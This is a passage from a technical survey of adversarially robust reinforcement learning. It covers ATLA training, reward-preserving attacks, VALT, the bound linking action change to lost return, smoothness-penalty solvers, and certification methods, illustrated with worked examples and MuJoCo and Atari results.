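In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent trains against an SA-RL attacker that learns at the same time. Each iteration has two parts:

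1. The attacker's weights stay fixed while the agent acts on its false observations. PPO then updates the agent.
2. The agent's weights stay fixed while the attacker collects a new batch of experience. PPO then updates the attacker.

The agent's training records have to contain the false observation ŝ that it acted on. Training its policy and advantage estimates on the true state s instead gave worse results. Under attack, the agent receives only ŝ, so it has to learn how to act on it.

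The next table gives clean return and then the lowest return over six types of attack, again for the median agent of 21.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Naive adversarial training | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
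| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

ATLA is clearly better than naive training, but without memory it has a lower attacked return than SA-PPO in every task. (The paper's text states the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d, but its own figures contradict this.) With memory, ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on those two tasks. The most robust agents combine ATLA, memory and the smoothness penalty. On Ant, adding the penalty raises attacked return from 716 to 3,765, which suggests that training against a good attacker is not enough to make the network smooth. These tests predate the stronger PA-AD attack, so the attacked returns may be too high.

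ATLA requires considerably more training and tuning than ordinary PPO. ATLA agents trained for 5 million simulation steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO agents, though both used 10 million on Ant. The attacker's learning rates also need tuning, and the agent sometimes needed a larger entropy bonus because exploration is harder under attack.

Zhang and colleagues say that training converged reliably, but robustness did not rise steadily. A Hopper agent with memory and the penalty scored 1,089 under RS after 60 per cent of its training, 3,181 after 80 per cent and 2,244 at the end. ATLA users would do well to test several saved versions of an agent and use fresh attacks for the final score.

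### Adjusting the strength of the attack

A curriculum, which starts with a small perturbation budget ε and gradually increases it, can also prevent early failure. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used one for the smoothness penalty in SA-PPO, raising ε from 0 to its full value over the first three-quarters of training and then holding it there. A curriculum needs no extra simulation, but someone has to choose the schedule. All the SA-PPO agents used the same schedule, so their results don't show how much it helped.

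A curriculum changes the budget over time but applies the same budget in every state. Schott and colleagues argue that the right budget depends on where the agent is. Suppose the car's route includes a tunnel barely wider than the car. On an open road, the car can recover from a large error in its position, but in the tunnel the same error causes a crash. Strong attacks near the tunnel can teach the agent to avoid it if there is another route, but if the tunnel is the only route, they make the task impossible and the agent learns nothing useful.

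Their solution, the reward-preserving attack, limits the attacker according to how much return the agent could still achieve. Let Q_clean be the best possible value of an action with no attack, and Q_worst the best possible value under the strongest attack. An attack is allowed only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve at least

Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

where α is a number from 0 to 1. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, at least 68 must remain achievable. A low α permits severe attacks and a high one permits only mild ones.

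The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. If we ignore a small correction, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean value. At α = 0.6, it must gain more than 1.5 points of worst-case value for each point of clean value it gives up. This requirement could prevent the extreme caution of the Ant agent that Li and colleagues trained against a very strong attacker.

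In a robot task nobody knows the best possible values, so Schott and colleagues estimate them from a slowly updated copy of the agent. A gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation, and a new value network predicts the return at different strengths. The program checks 40 strengths for the largest that meets the α condition. It then draws a random strength, usually below this limit, so that the value network trains on both milder and stronger attacks.

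The method was tested on HalfCheetah with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that resembles DDPG but has a stochastic policy. All the agents learned the task before any attacks began. Agents that then trained against attacks of one constant strength did well at that strength but not at very different ones. Agents trained with strengths drawn at random from a uniform distribution were robust to a wider range of attacks. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 had the highest return at every non-zero test strength, and it also kept a higher return without attacks than the uniformly trained agents.

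This evidence is promising but limited. It comes from one robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so the results provide little evidence about the early failures on Hopper. The main comparison also uses the same type of gradient attack for training and testing, which is an easier test than a newly trained SA-RL attacker. The method needs additional value networks and must check many attack strengths at each step, and the reported agents trained under attack for 30 million steps.

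### Removing the separately trained attacker

ATLA needs so much simulation because the agent and the attacker each require their own experience. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this doubles the number of samples. ATLA is also hard to combine with off-policy algorithms such as DDPG and SAC, which save simulation time by reusing old experience. That experience comes from earlier versions of the agent, but the attacker has to learn from the current agent's behaviour.

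Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), relies on the fact that every point the agent loses is a point the attacker gains. If the agent has a network Q(s, a) that predicts its return under future attacks, the attacker's value for showing ŝ in state s is

−Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a)

A separate value network for the attacker would learn the same numbers with the opposite sign, so the method does without one. It can also train Q on old experience. The simulator's response depends only on the true state and the action, so a stored record (s, a, r, s′) is still correct whatever observation led to the action. Without the softening that VALT adds, the training target would be

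r + γ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Σ_a′ π(a′|ŝ′) Q(s′, a′)

The minimum uses the current policy, so the simulated attack stays up to date. This Q network also accounts for later attacks, unlike the one in the RS attack.

Nakanishi and colleagues make the attacker less extreme by replacing the strict minimum with a probability distribution over false observations, and they penalise the attacker when this distribution departs from a uniform one. A larger penalty coefficient gives a milder attack. In the earlier example of the car beside the wall, one false reading led to an action worth 88 and the other to an action worth 20. A strict attacker would always choose the second. With a KL penalty and a coefficient of 34, a softened attacker would choose it about 88 per cent of the time, which gives the agent an expected value of about 28 instead of 20.

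Nakanishi and colleagues built two algorithms on this scheme, using SAC as the base, and report that both are robust and use samples efficiently. Neither needs extra simulation steps for the attacker. Each update does require a calculation over possible false observations, but this is usually worthwhile when experience comes from a slow simulator or a real robot. The main risk is that the training attack relies on the agent's own critic, so a badly trained critic could leave the agent training against a weak attack. The policy also acts on a single observation at a time, so it still can't tell apart two true states that produce the same false observation.

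## How a change in action bounds the loss of return

An agent can train with a smoothness penalty without facing an attacker that learns. The hope is that an agent whose actions change little under attack will lose little return. Zhang and colleagues proved an inequality that supports this hope. They also proved that a more obvious aim, a policy that does best under attack in every state, can be impossible.

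### The value of a fixed policy under attack

The equation given earlier for a fixed policy's value under the strongest attack is a Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Applying it repeatedly makes any starting guess converge to the true values. If a guess is wrong by at most 10 points in every state, then after one round with γ = 0.99 it is wrong by at most 9.9 points, because the guess enters only through the discounted value of the next state, and taking the minimum over the same false observations can't increase the error. The error shrinks by at least 1 per cent per round, so an initial error of 100 points falls below 1 point within 459 rounds.

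This procedure evaluates a policy but doesn't improve it. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can improve a policy one state at a time, since switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of another. This no longer works under attack, because the agent's response to one observation affects every true state in which the attacker can show that observation. A response that raises the value of one of those states may lower the value of another.

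### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay (action A1) or move to the next state (A2). It earns 1 point for leaving S1 and 1 point for each step that it stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. (The transitions listed in the paper's appendix conflict with its rewards, but this version reproduces the paper's values.) The attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

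With no attack, the best policy leaves S1 and then stays where it is. It earns a point at every step, so with γ = 0.99 each state is worth 100. Under attack, the same policy never earns a point, so its value is 0. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows it S2, so it stays. When it is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows it S1, so it moves on.

An agent that flips a coin at every step earns a point half the time, so each state is worth 50. The attacker can't lower this, because the agent's actions don't depend on what it sees.

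No deterministic policy does as well as the coin-flip policy in all three states. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay for some observations and move for others, so the attacker can induce the wrong action every time. The other two always stay or always move, and each has a value below 50 in at least one state. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues found the difference unsurprising, because the agent and the attacker are playing a zero-sum game, where being unpredictable often helps.

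### Why no policy is best in every state

The attacker in this example could always show S1, so that the agent acts in every state as it does on seeing S1. A policy that reacts to its observations can therefore do no better under attack than one that uses the same action probabilities in every state, so the table compares only policies with fixed probabilities. It gives their values under the strongest attack, alongside the ordinary optimum. The rows for 90 and 99 per cent follow from the Bellman equation, and the others are in the paper.

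| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Stay 50 per cent of the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90 per cent of the time | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay 99 per cent of the time | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No policy is best in every state. The best policy from S2 is worth 100, which requires earning a point at every step, so the agent must stay whichever observation the attacker might show. But an agent that always stays never leaves S1 if it starts there, and so earns nothing, while the coin is worth 50 from S1.

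*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that a group of agents facing the strongest attack on their observations may also have no joint policy that is best in every state.

This result is less of a problem for training than it sounds, because PPO maximises the average return over the states in which episodes start, and in a finite problem some policy always has the highest such average under attack. The best policy depends on those starting states. If every episode starts in S1, staying about 90 per cent of the time is best. If the three starts are equally likely, always staying is best, with an average return of 67. The result does rule out a method that improves the policy separately in each state and ends with one that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for other definitions of "optimal", or for policies with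 memory.

### When the ordinary optimum is also robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, replied that states like these are rare. They assume that a false observation never changes which action is best. If Q* gives the action values of the best policy without attacks, every ŝ in B(s) must satisfy

argmaxₐ Q*(ŝ, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a)

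Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later called the model with this narrower perturbation set an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP) in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*.

Under the condition, the ordinary optimum is also the most robust policy. It takes the action with the highest Q*, and a false observation doesn't change that action, so it gets the same return with or without an attack. No other policy can do better under attack, because an attack never raises a policy's value and the optimum already has the highest value without one. In the three-state example, the attacker could still swap S2 and S3, which share a best action, but it would have to report S1 truthfully, so the ordinary optimum would keep its 100 points.

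Finding this policy by repeated updates is harder than scoring a fixed one. Li and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with

r + γ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(ŝ′, a′))

averaged over the next state s′. Here the policy changes along with Q. Under the condition, this update leaves Q* unchanged, but it doesn't always shrink errors as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy does. Li and colleagues show only that in smooth environments it ends close to Q*.

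According to the 2024 paper, ordinary agents are easy to fool even if the ordinary optimum is robust, because training makes a network's errors small on average but not everywhere. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1, a network that picks the wrong action in ten intervals, spaced 0.1 apart and each 0.0001 wide, is wrong in only 0.1 per cent of states. But every state is within 0.05 of one of these intervals, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can always cause a mistake. Li and colleagues prove that such errors remain possible however small the average error is, and that limiting the largest error removes them.

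### How realistic the condition is

Where Q* is continuous, the best action can change between two nearby states only by passing through a tie between actions. The condition can therefore fail only within ε of a tie or of a jump in Q*. Li and colleagues estimate that such states make up roughly εᵈ of all states, where d is the number of coordinates. This share is very small when d is large, and in their 2025 version they call the difference between an ISA-MDP and an SA-MDP negligible in complex environments.

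This estimate looks too optimistic. It fits ties at isolated points, but ties usually form the whole boundary between regions where different actions are best, such as a curve in two dimensions or a surface in three. The states within reach of this boundary form a band whose volume is proportional to ε in any number of dimensions. An example in the 2024 paper leaves a set of states of size about 2ε exposed, even when the network's largest error is close to zero.

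The band can be wide. Suppose a robot has 11 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack budget is 0.075, as in Hopper. If the best action switches when one coordinate crosses its mean, about 6 per cent of states are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push the observation across it. If the switch depends equally on all 11 coordinates, about 20 per cent are, because the attacker can shift them all at once.

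A small band may still matter if the agent spends most of its time there. If an agent balancing a pole could only push left or right with a fixed force, the best push would switch direction near the upright position, where a good agent keeps the pole.

Continuous actions are a bigger problem for the condition. The proofs assume a finite list of actions. If the best force increases smoothly with the pole's angle, almost any error in the angle changes the best force a little, so almost no false observation meets the condition. The 2025 paper applies its method to PPO on MuJoCo robots, but success there would not show that the condition holds.

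The condition is most believable for Atari games at a budget of 1/255. A change too small to see is unlikely to turn one game situation into another, so the best action should stay the same. Li and colleagues give examples in which an attack changes the action a DQN agent takes but not the best action.

Even where the condition fails, the loss may be small, because the two actions have almost the same value near a tie. If Q* changes by at most L for each unit of change in the observation, a misled optimal agent loses at most 2Lε at each step, or 2Lε/(1 − γ) in total. Serious losses occur where Q* changes abruptly, such as when a car is beside a wall. Even when a single policy is best both with and without attacks, training may fail to learn it, as Li and colleagues found with PPO-style training against strong attackers.

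### Deriving the bound

Zhang and colleagues' inequality applies whether or not false observations change the best action. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If an agent pushes right with probability 0.9 at the true observation and 0.7 at a false one, and otherwise pushes left, the distance is 0.2. Let D be the largest such distance over all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s), and let M be the largest absolute reward for a single step.

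1. Treat the attacked agent as a second policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)). Its ordinary value is the value of π under attack. In every state, the total variation distance between π and π′ is at most D.

2. Compare the two policies in the same state. Their expected rewards for the next step differ by at most M Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|, which is at most 2DM.

3. Allow for drift. Different actions lead to different states, and each step adds at most D to the distance between the two policies' state distributions. After t steps this distance is at most tD, which can change the expected reward at that step by up to a further 2tDM.

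4. Add up the differences with discounting. The sum of γᵗ over all steps is 1/(1 − γ), and the sum of tγᵗ is γ/(1 − γ)². The loss of value is therefore at most

2DM [ 1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)² ] = 2DM/(1 − γ)²

The first term in the brackets is the loss from acting differently in the same states, and the second is the loss from ending up in different states. Zhang and colleagues obtain both terms from a constrained policy optimisation theorem by Achiam and colleagues (2017), which bounds the difference in value between any two policies.

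### The 2026 correction

The 2020 paper gives the constant in front of D as 2M[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. The first term in the brackets should be 1/(1 − γ), not 1. The proof averages over the states the agent visits, with weights that add up to 1. This gives the loss per step, which must be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) to get the total over the episode. Without that factor, the formula counts the loss from acting differently at only one step.

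Andam and colleagues pointed out the omission in 2026 and gave the corrected constant, 2M/(1 − γ)². They call the error minor, and it is at γ = 0.99, where the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000 for M = 1.

The 2020 formula can still give a bound below the true loss, most clearly when γ is small. Take γ = 0.5 and an agent that earns 1 point per step until its first mistake and −1 per step from then on. It makes no mistakes on true observations, but under attack it makes one with probability 0.1 at each step. Its value falls from 2 to 1.27, a loss of 0.73. The 2020 formula bounds the loss at 0.6, and the corrected one bounds it at 0.8.

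Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance over all states with the average distance over the states the agent visits when it isn't attacked. This version suits an agent that is sensitive in only a few rare states, and it matches what training computes. The training data come from the policy before its latest update, so Andam and colleagues add a term for how far the policy has moved since. PPO's clipping is meant to keep that movement small.

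### How much the bound says

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 20,000 × D. Every value lies between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100, and the bound gives no useful limit once D exceeds 0.005.

A distance of 0.005 is so small that an attack on a PPO policy with one motor exceeds it by shifting the mean action by more than about 1.3 per cent of the policy's standard deviation. For a deterministic policy, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes at all. Changing the action in just one state therefore makes D equal to 1 and the bound useless.

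Subtracting 0.5 from every reward halves the bound. The clean and attacked values both fall by 50 points, so the loss is unchanged, but the largest absolute reward is now 0.5, which reduces the constant to 10,000.

A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked whether γ/(1 − γ)² could be replaced by the much smaller γ/(1 − γ). It can't, as the following example shows. An agent earns 1 point per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards. It makes no mistakes on true observations, but under attack it makes one with probability D at each step. The table compares its loss with the bounds for γ = 0.99.

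| D | Bound, rewards 0 to 1 | Bound, rewards −0.5 to 0.5 | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 92 |

With the reviewer's change, the 2020 formula would allow a loss of only 0.2 at D = 0.001, but the fragile agent loses 9.1. So for very small distances, the bound is close to the actual loss in tasks where mistakes are hardest to recover from. It greatly overestimates the loss in most other tasks, because it assumes that every change of action is the most harmful one possible and that the agent never recovers. A walking robot that slightly misplaces a foot can usually correct itself on the next step.

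### From the bound to a training penalty

Rearranged, the inequality puts a floor under the attacked value:

attacked value ≥ clean value − 2DM/(1 − γ)²

Training can raise this lower bound by increasing the clean value or reducing D. An objective with a smoothness penalty does both, so the inequality is a good reason to use one. The objective needs both parts, because an agent that chooses actions by coin flip has D = 0 but may have a poor clean value.

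The inequality doesn't guarantee that the trained agent is robust. A penalty weight of 20,000 would make smoothness matter far more than return, and Andam and colleagues note that earlier methods leave out such constants for this reason. Those methods use a much smaller weight κ, chosen by trial and error. Training then no longer maximises the floor, and the resulting D is usually too large for the bound to be useful. Any claim of robustness therefore has to rest on testing the agent against attacks or on computed limits to its outputs.

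An agent with a large D isn't necessarily fragile either, since many changes of action are harmless. Andam and colleagues derive other bounds that account for how much a changed action reduces the return.

Another reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked about tasks in which the agent must act very differently in neighbouring states. The three-state example is such a task. Without attacks, the best policy must leave S1 and stay in S2, so D is 1. A heavy enough penalty would push the agent towards acting the same way in every state. Staying 90 per cent of the time is a good choice against an attacker who can show the agent any state, but it loses between 34 and 39 of the 100 points when there is no attack.

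## Finding the worst observation during training

The smoothness penalty depends on the false observation that changes the action most, so training has to find that observation before it can reduce the change. For a batch of states, the loss is

ordinary loss + κ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Rₛ(ŝ)

where Rₛ(ŝ) measures how far the action at ŝ lies from the action at s. This maximum is the inner maximisation. The answer changes whenever the weights do, so the algorithm has to solve it afresh for every state in every batch.

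Checking every corner of B(s) becomes infeasible as the number of coordinates grows. Hopper's 11 coordinates give 2,048 corners, but Ant's 111 give about 2.6 × 10³³. With a neural network, the worst observation may also not be at a corner. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two approximate methods. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) searches for a bad observation, while convex relaxation computes an upper bound on how bad any observation in B(s) can be.

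### Why plain gradient ascent stalls

For PPO, Rₛ(ŝ) is the quantity the MAD attack maximises, the squared change in mean action scaled by the policy's variance. Gradient ascent can't start from the true state s, though that is the obvious choice, because the gradient there is 0. For example, with one motor, a mean action of 3s and a standard deviation of 1, Rₛ(ŝ) = 9(ŝ − s)² and its gradient is 18(ŝ − s), which is 0 at ŝ = s. A step of any size would leave ŝ where it was, so the penalty would be 0 in every state and training would have nothing to reduce.

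DDPG's penalty uses the unsquared distance between the policy's actions at s and ŝ. Its gradient is undefined at ŝ = s, so the search must also start slightly away from s. DQN usually doesn't have this problem because its penalty compares the values of different actions at the same ŝ, and that difference normally has a nonzero gradient at the true state.

### Searching with SGLD

SGLD adds random noise to each gradient step:

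1. Start with ŝ = s.
2. Compute the gradient of Rₛ at ŝ.
3. Move ŝ along the gradient and add Gaussian noise.
4. Clip each coordinate to within ε of its true value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and use the final ŝ in the penalty.

With step size η, temperature T and a standard normal random vector ξ, steps 3 and 4 are

ŝ ← clip[ ŝ + η∇Rₛ(ŝ) + √(2ηT) ξ ]

In the first round, the noise moves ŝ away from s, where the gradient is zero, and the gradient then points further away from s. Once the search ends, the optimiser holds ŝ fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the two actions closer together.

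Two details in the 2020 paper could mislead someone implementing this search. The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would lead the search back to s, where the penalty is smallest. Zhang and colleagues also set a parameter β to 10⁻⁵ and call it both an inverse temperature and a temperature. Only temperature makes sense. On Hopper, with a budget of ε = 0.075 and a step size of η = 0.0075, an inverse temperature of 10⁻⁵ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 39, or about 500 times the budget. A temperature of 10⁻⁵ gives about 0.0004, a twentieth of the step size.

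With noise that small, ten steps of the formula in the one-motor example would typically end only about 3 per cent of the way to the edge of B(s). The MAD attack avoids this by using only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient, so every coordinate moves by exactly η and ten steps of ε/10 can reach the edge. SA-PPO uses the same number and size of steps, which suggests that its training search works the same way.

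SGLD always returns an observation in B(s), so it can underestimate the largest possible change in action but never overestimate it. Langevin noise can help the search escape shallow local maxima, but ten steps with little noise give it few chances to do so. A low penalty may therefore mean either that the policy is smooth or that the search failed to find the worst observation.

### Bounding the output instead

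Interval bound propagation avoids the search by passing the whole box B(s) through the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a linear layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the biases. At a ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with 0, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for every output.

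These limits are always valid but often too wide, because the method forgets that all the units share the same input. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

f(s) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s + 0.5)

If the true state is s = 0 and the budget is ε = 0.1, the first unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so interval bounds put the output between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. But an output of 0.3 would require the input to be −0.1 for the first unit and +0.1 for the second. For any single input in the box, both units are positive and the output is (s + 1) − (s + 0.5) = 0.5. If f were a policy's mean action, with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty would be 0.2² = 0.04 for a change that cannot occur. Training could lower this penalty by shrinking the weights, without making the policy more robust.

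Backward bounds keep track of the shared input by writing the output as a linear function of each earlier layer in turn, until only the input is left. In the example, the two s terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5.

A ReLU unit that may be on or off needs an approximation because its graph has a bend. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the unit's output is never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and never below a line such as z or 0. The backward method replaces the unit with these lines. This is a convex relaxation, because the lines bound a convex region that contains the bent graph. The region includes every real output and some impossible ones, so the computed maximum is never below the true one. The table gives the results for the same network at two budgets, and at a budget of 0.6 the second unit can switch off.

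| ε | True output | Interval bounds | Backward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Backward bounds are exact here only because the network is so small. In a larger one, the errors from many on-or-off units add up.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods using the auto_LiRPA software library. The resulting limit is a function of the network's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. If the limit becomes small, the true worst case must also be small, which SGLD can't guarantee.

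### What each solver costs

SGLD used 10 steps for PPO and 5 for DDPG, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through the policy network. Total training time grows less than tenfold because these networks are small and the simulator takes most of the time.

Interval bounds require about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use them alone because other researchers had found training with only these bounds to be unstable. The combined bounds take a few times as long as a forward pass, or about three times as long in an efficient implementation. The tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower.

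The difference in training time is easier to see in Atari games, where the networks are larger. On a single graphics card, ordinary DQN trained in about 15 hours, SA-DQN with a gradient search in 40, and SA-DQN with convex relaxation in 50. Neither approach gave the higher return under attack in every task, so the looser bounds of convex relaxation are justified mainly where it works well in practice or where someone needs a proof.

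### Raising the budget gradually

SA-DDPG and SA-DQN raise ε gradually, as SA-PPO does, but only after a period with no penalty. The 2020 schedules were as follows, in millions of steps:

| Algorithm | No penalty | ε rising | Full ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper and Walker2d | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| SA-DDPG | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SA-DQN | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0 the only allowed observation is the true one, so PPO's and DDPG's penalties are zero and the agent trains only on its task. As ε increases, a smooth policy's change in action grows roughly in proportion to ε. PPO's penalty squares this change, so at half the full ε the penalty is only about a quarter of its full value.

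Increasing the budget gradually matters more for convex relaxation, because the bounds loosen as the box grows. In the small network above, the interval bounds are 0.4 wide at ε = 0.1 but 2.3 wide at ε = 0.6, although the true range grows only from 0 to 0.1. If training started with the full budget, an untrained network could have a large penalty mostly because of loose bounds, and the easiest way to reduce it would be to give nearly the same action for every observation.

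The drawback is that the agent spends little time training at the budget it will face in tests. SA-DQN uses that budget only for the last twelfth of training, so the penalty may still be changing the policy when training stops.

### What the bounds prove about actions

For DQN, the bounds can prove that an attack won't change the action. Let a* be the network's best action at s. For every other action a, convex relaxation gives an upper limit on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over all ŝ in B(s). If none of these limits is above zero, a* stays the best action for every observation in B(s).

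With ε = 1/255, Zhang and colleagues could certify every action that their relaxation-trained agents took in test episodes of Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner. They could certify none for ordinary DQN or for agents trained with a gradient search. But the search-trained Pong agent still kept its perfect score under attack, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack would succeed.

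A deployed agent receives only the observation ŝ, not the true state s, but the method still works. If ŝ is within ε of s, then s is within ε of ŝ, so a program can compute the bounds around ŝ. If the action is the same everywhere in that box, it is also the action for s.

Almost any error in the observation slightly changes the continuous actions of PPO and DDPG, so the bounds can only limit the size of the change. For DDPG on Hopper, where each motor's action is between −1 and 1, the penalty reduced the certified limit on the distance between the actions chosen with and without the error from 2.61 to 0.05. On InvertedPendulum, the limit fell only from 0.99 to 0.79, although the same agent kept all 1,000 points under the attacks tested. The certificate measures how sensitive the actions are to errors, and this sensitivity may not affect the return much.

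For PPO, Zhang and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the policy's outputs at s and ŝ. The average bound fell from 32 for ordinary agents to 0.12 for SA-PPO agents on Hopper, and from 925,140 to 3.5 on Humanoid. The ordinary agents' high figures may be due more to loose bounds than to their behaviour, even though Zhang and colleagues used a tighter bounding method for them than for the SA-PPO agents.

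For two Gaussians with the same covariance, a KL divergence of 0.12 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on lost return was already useless at distances above 0.005, so even the smoothed Hopper agent is far from having a useful guarantee on its return.

### From actions to returns

If the bounds certify every action in an episode, the attacker can't change what happens, so the agent earns the same return as it would without the attack, given the same starting state and random events. This was the case in the Pong tests, but those tests prove nothing about episodes with other starting states.

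The argument fails if even one step is uncertified, because a different action may lead to states that the original episode never reached. It would then be necessary to simulate every possible action. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ trajectories to check, or about 3.5 billion for 20 steps and 3 actions. The number may be higher still, because the new trajectories can contain uncertified steps of their own. The 2020 paper mistakenly prints the formula as nᵐ, which would give 8,000.

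*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a search of this kind to find an absolute lower bound on return, but the search is practical only if few actions can change. Continuous actions are harder because there are infinitely many to try, and proving a bound would require limits on how each one affects the reward and the next state.

### Certifying returns by adding noise

Randomised smoothing certifies the return without certifying each action. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts on it. The noise partly hides the attacker's changes, because an observation shifted by much less than σ is hard to tell from an ordinary noisy one.

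Their attacker has a budget for the whole episode, not for each coordinate at each step. If δₜ is the change at step t, the limit is

√( Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² ) ≤ B

The attacker can save this budget for the moments that matter, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong, and can react to everything that has happened so far. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when there is no attack, its probability of success under any such attack is at least

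Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An agent that wins 95 per cent of the time is certain to win at least 74 per cent if B = σ, but only 36 per cent if B = 2σ.

The proof is difficult because an attacker who reacts to earlier events also reacts to earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an attacker still can't do more damage than one who uses the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation, in a task designed so that this coordinate alone determines the outcome. The bound is therefore the best possible without assumptions about the task, though attacks do much less damage in most tasks.

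For a score with many possible values, they run 10,000 episodes to estimate how often the agent exceeds each score, apply the formula to each probability, and add up the results to bound the average score with 95 per cent confidence. In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, this bound was higher than the return that undefended agents earned under attack. The bounds were much weaker for full games of Pong because they did not scale with the length of the game.

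The different budget makes these guarantees hard to compare with the SA-DQN results. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 1/255 requires an episode budget of 0.33 for one frame and about 3.3 for 100 frames. An agent that normally wins 95 per cent of the time would need a σ of about 2, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, to be guaranteed even a 50 per cent chance of winning against the 100-frame change. Noise that strong would almost certainly hide the ball. The guarantee also covers only the agent with noise added, which may earn less reward than the original when there is no attack.

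*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly. It finds the lowest average return among all distributions over episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This is a convex problem with only two unknowns. Suppose an agent earns 100 points in 90 per cent of episodes and 20 in the rest, an average of 92. If the limit on total variation distance is 0.3, the worst case moves 30 per cent of the probability from 100 points to 20, and the average falls to 68.

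Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than earlier methods. Their advantage over Kumar and colleagues must come from how the two methods handle a limited number of episodes. If the distribution of unattacked returns were known exactly, Kumar and colleagues' bound could not be improved, because a single task can reach it at every score at once.

### Lower bounds for agents that avoid risk

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the ReCePS method to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

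(1/β) log E[ exp(βG) ]

Here G is the return and β is a negative number. For β near zero, the score is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance, so unpredictable returns lower it. Suppose one agent always earns a return of 0.8, while another earns a return of 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second agent has the higher average, 0.9, but at β = −2 it scores about 0.75, while the first scores 0.8.

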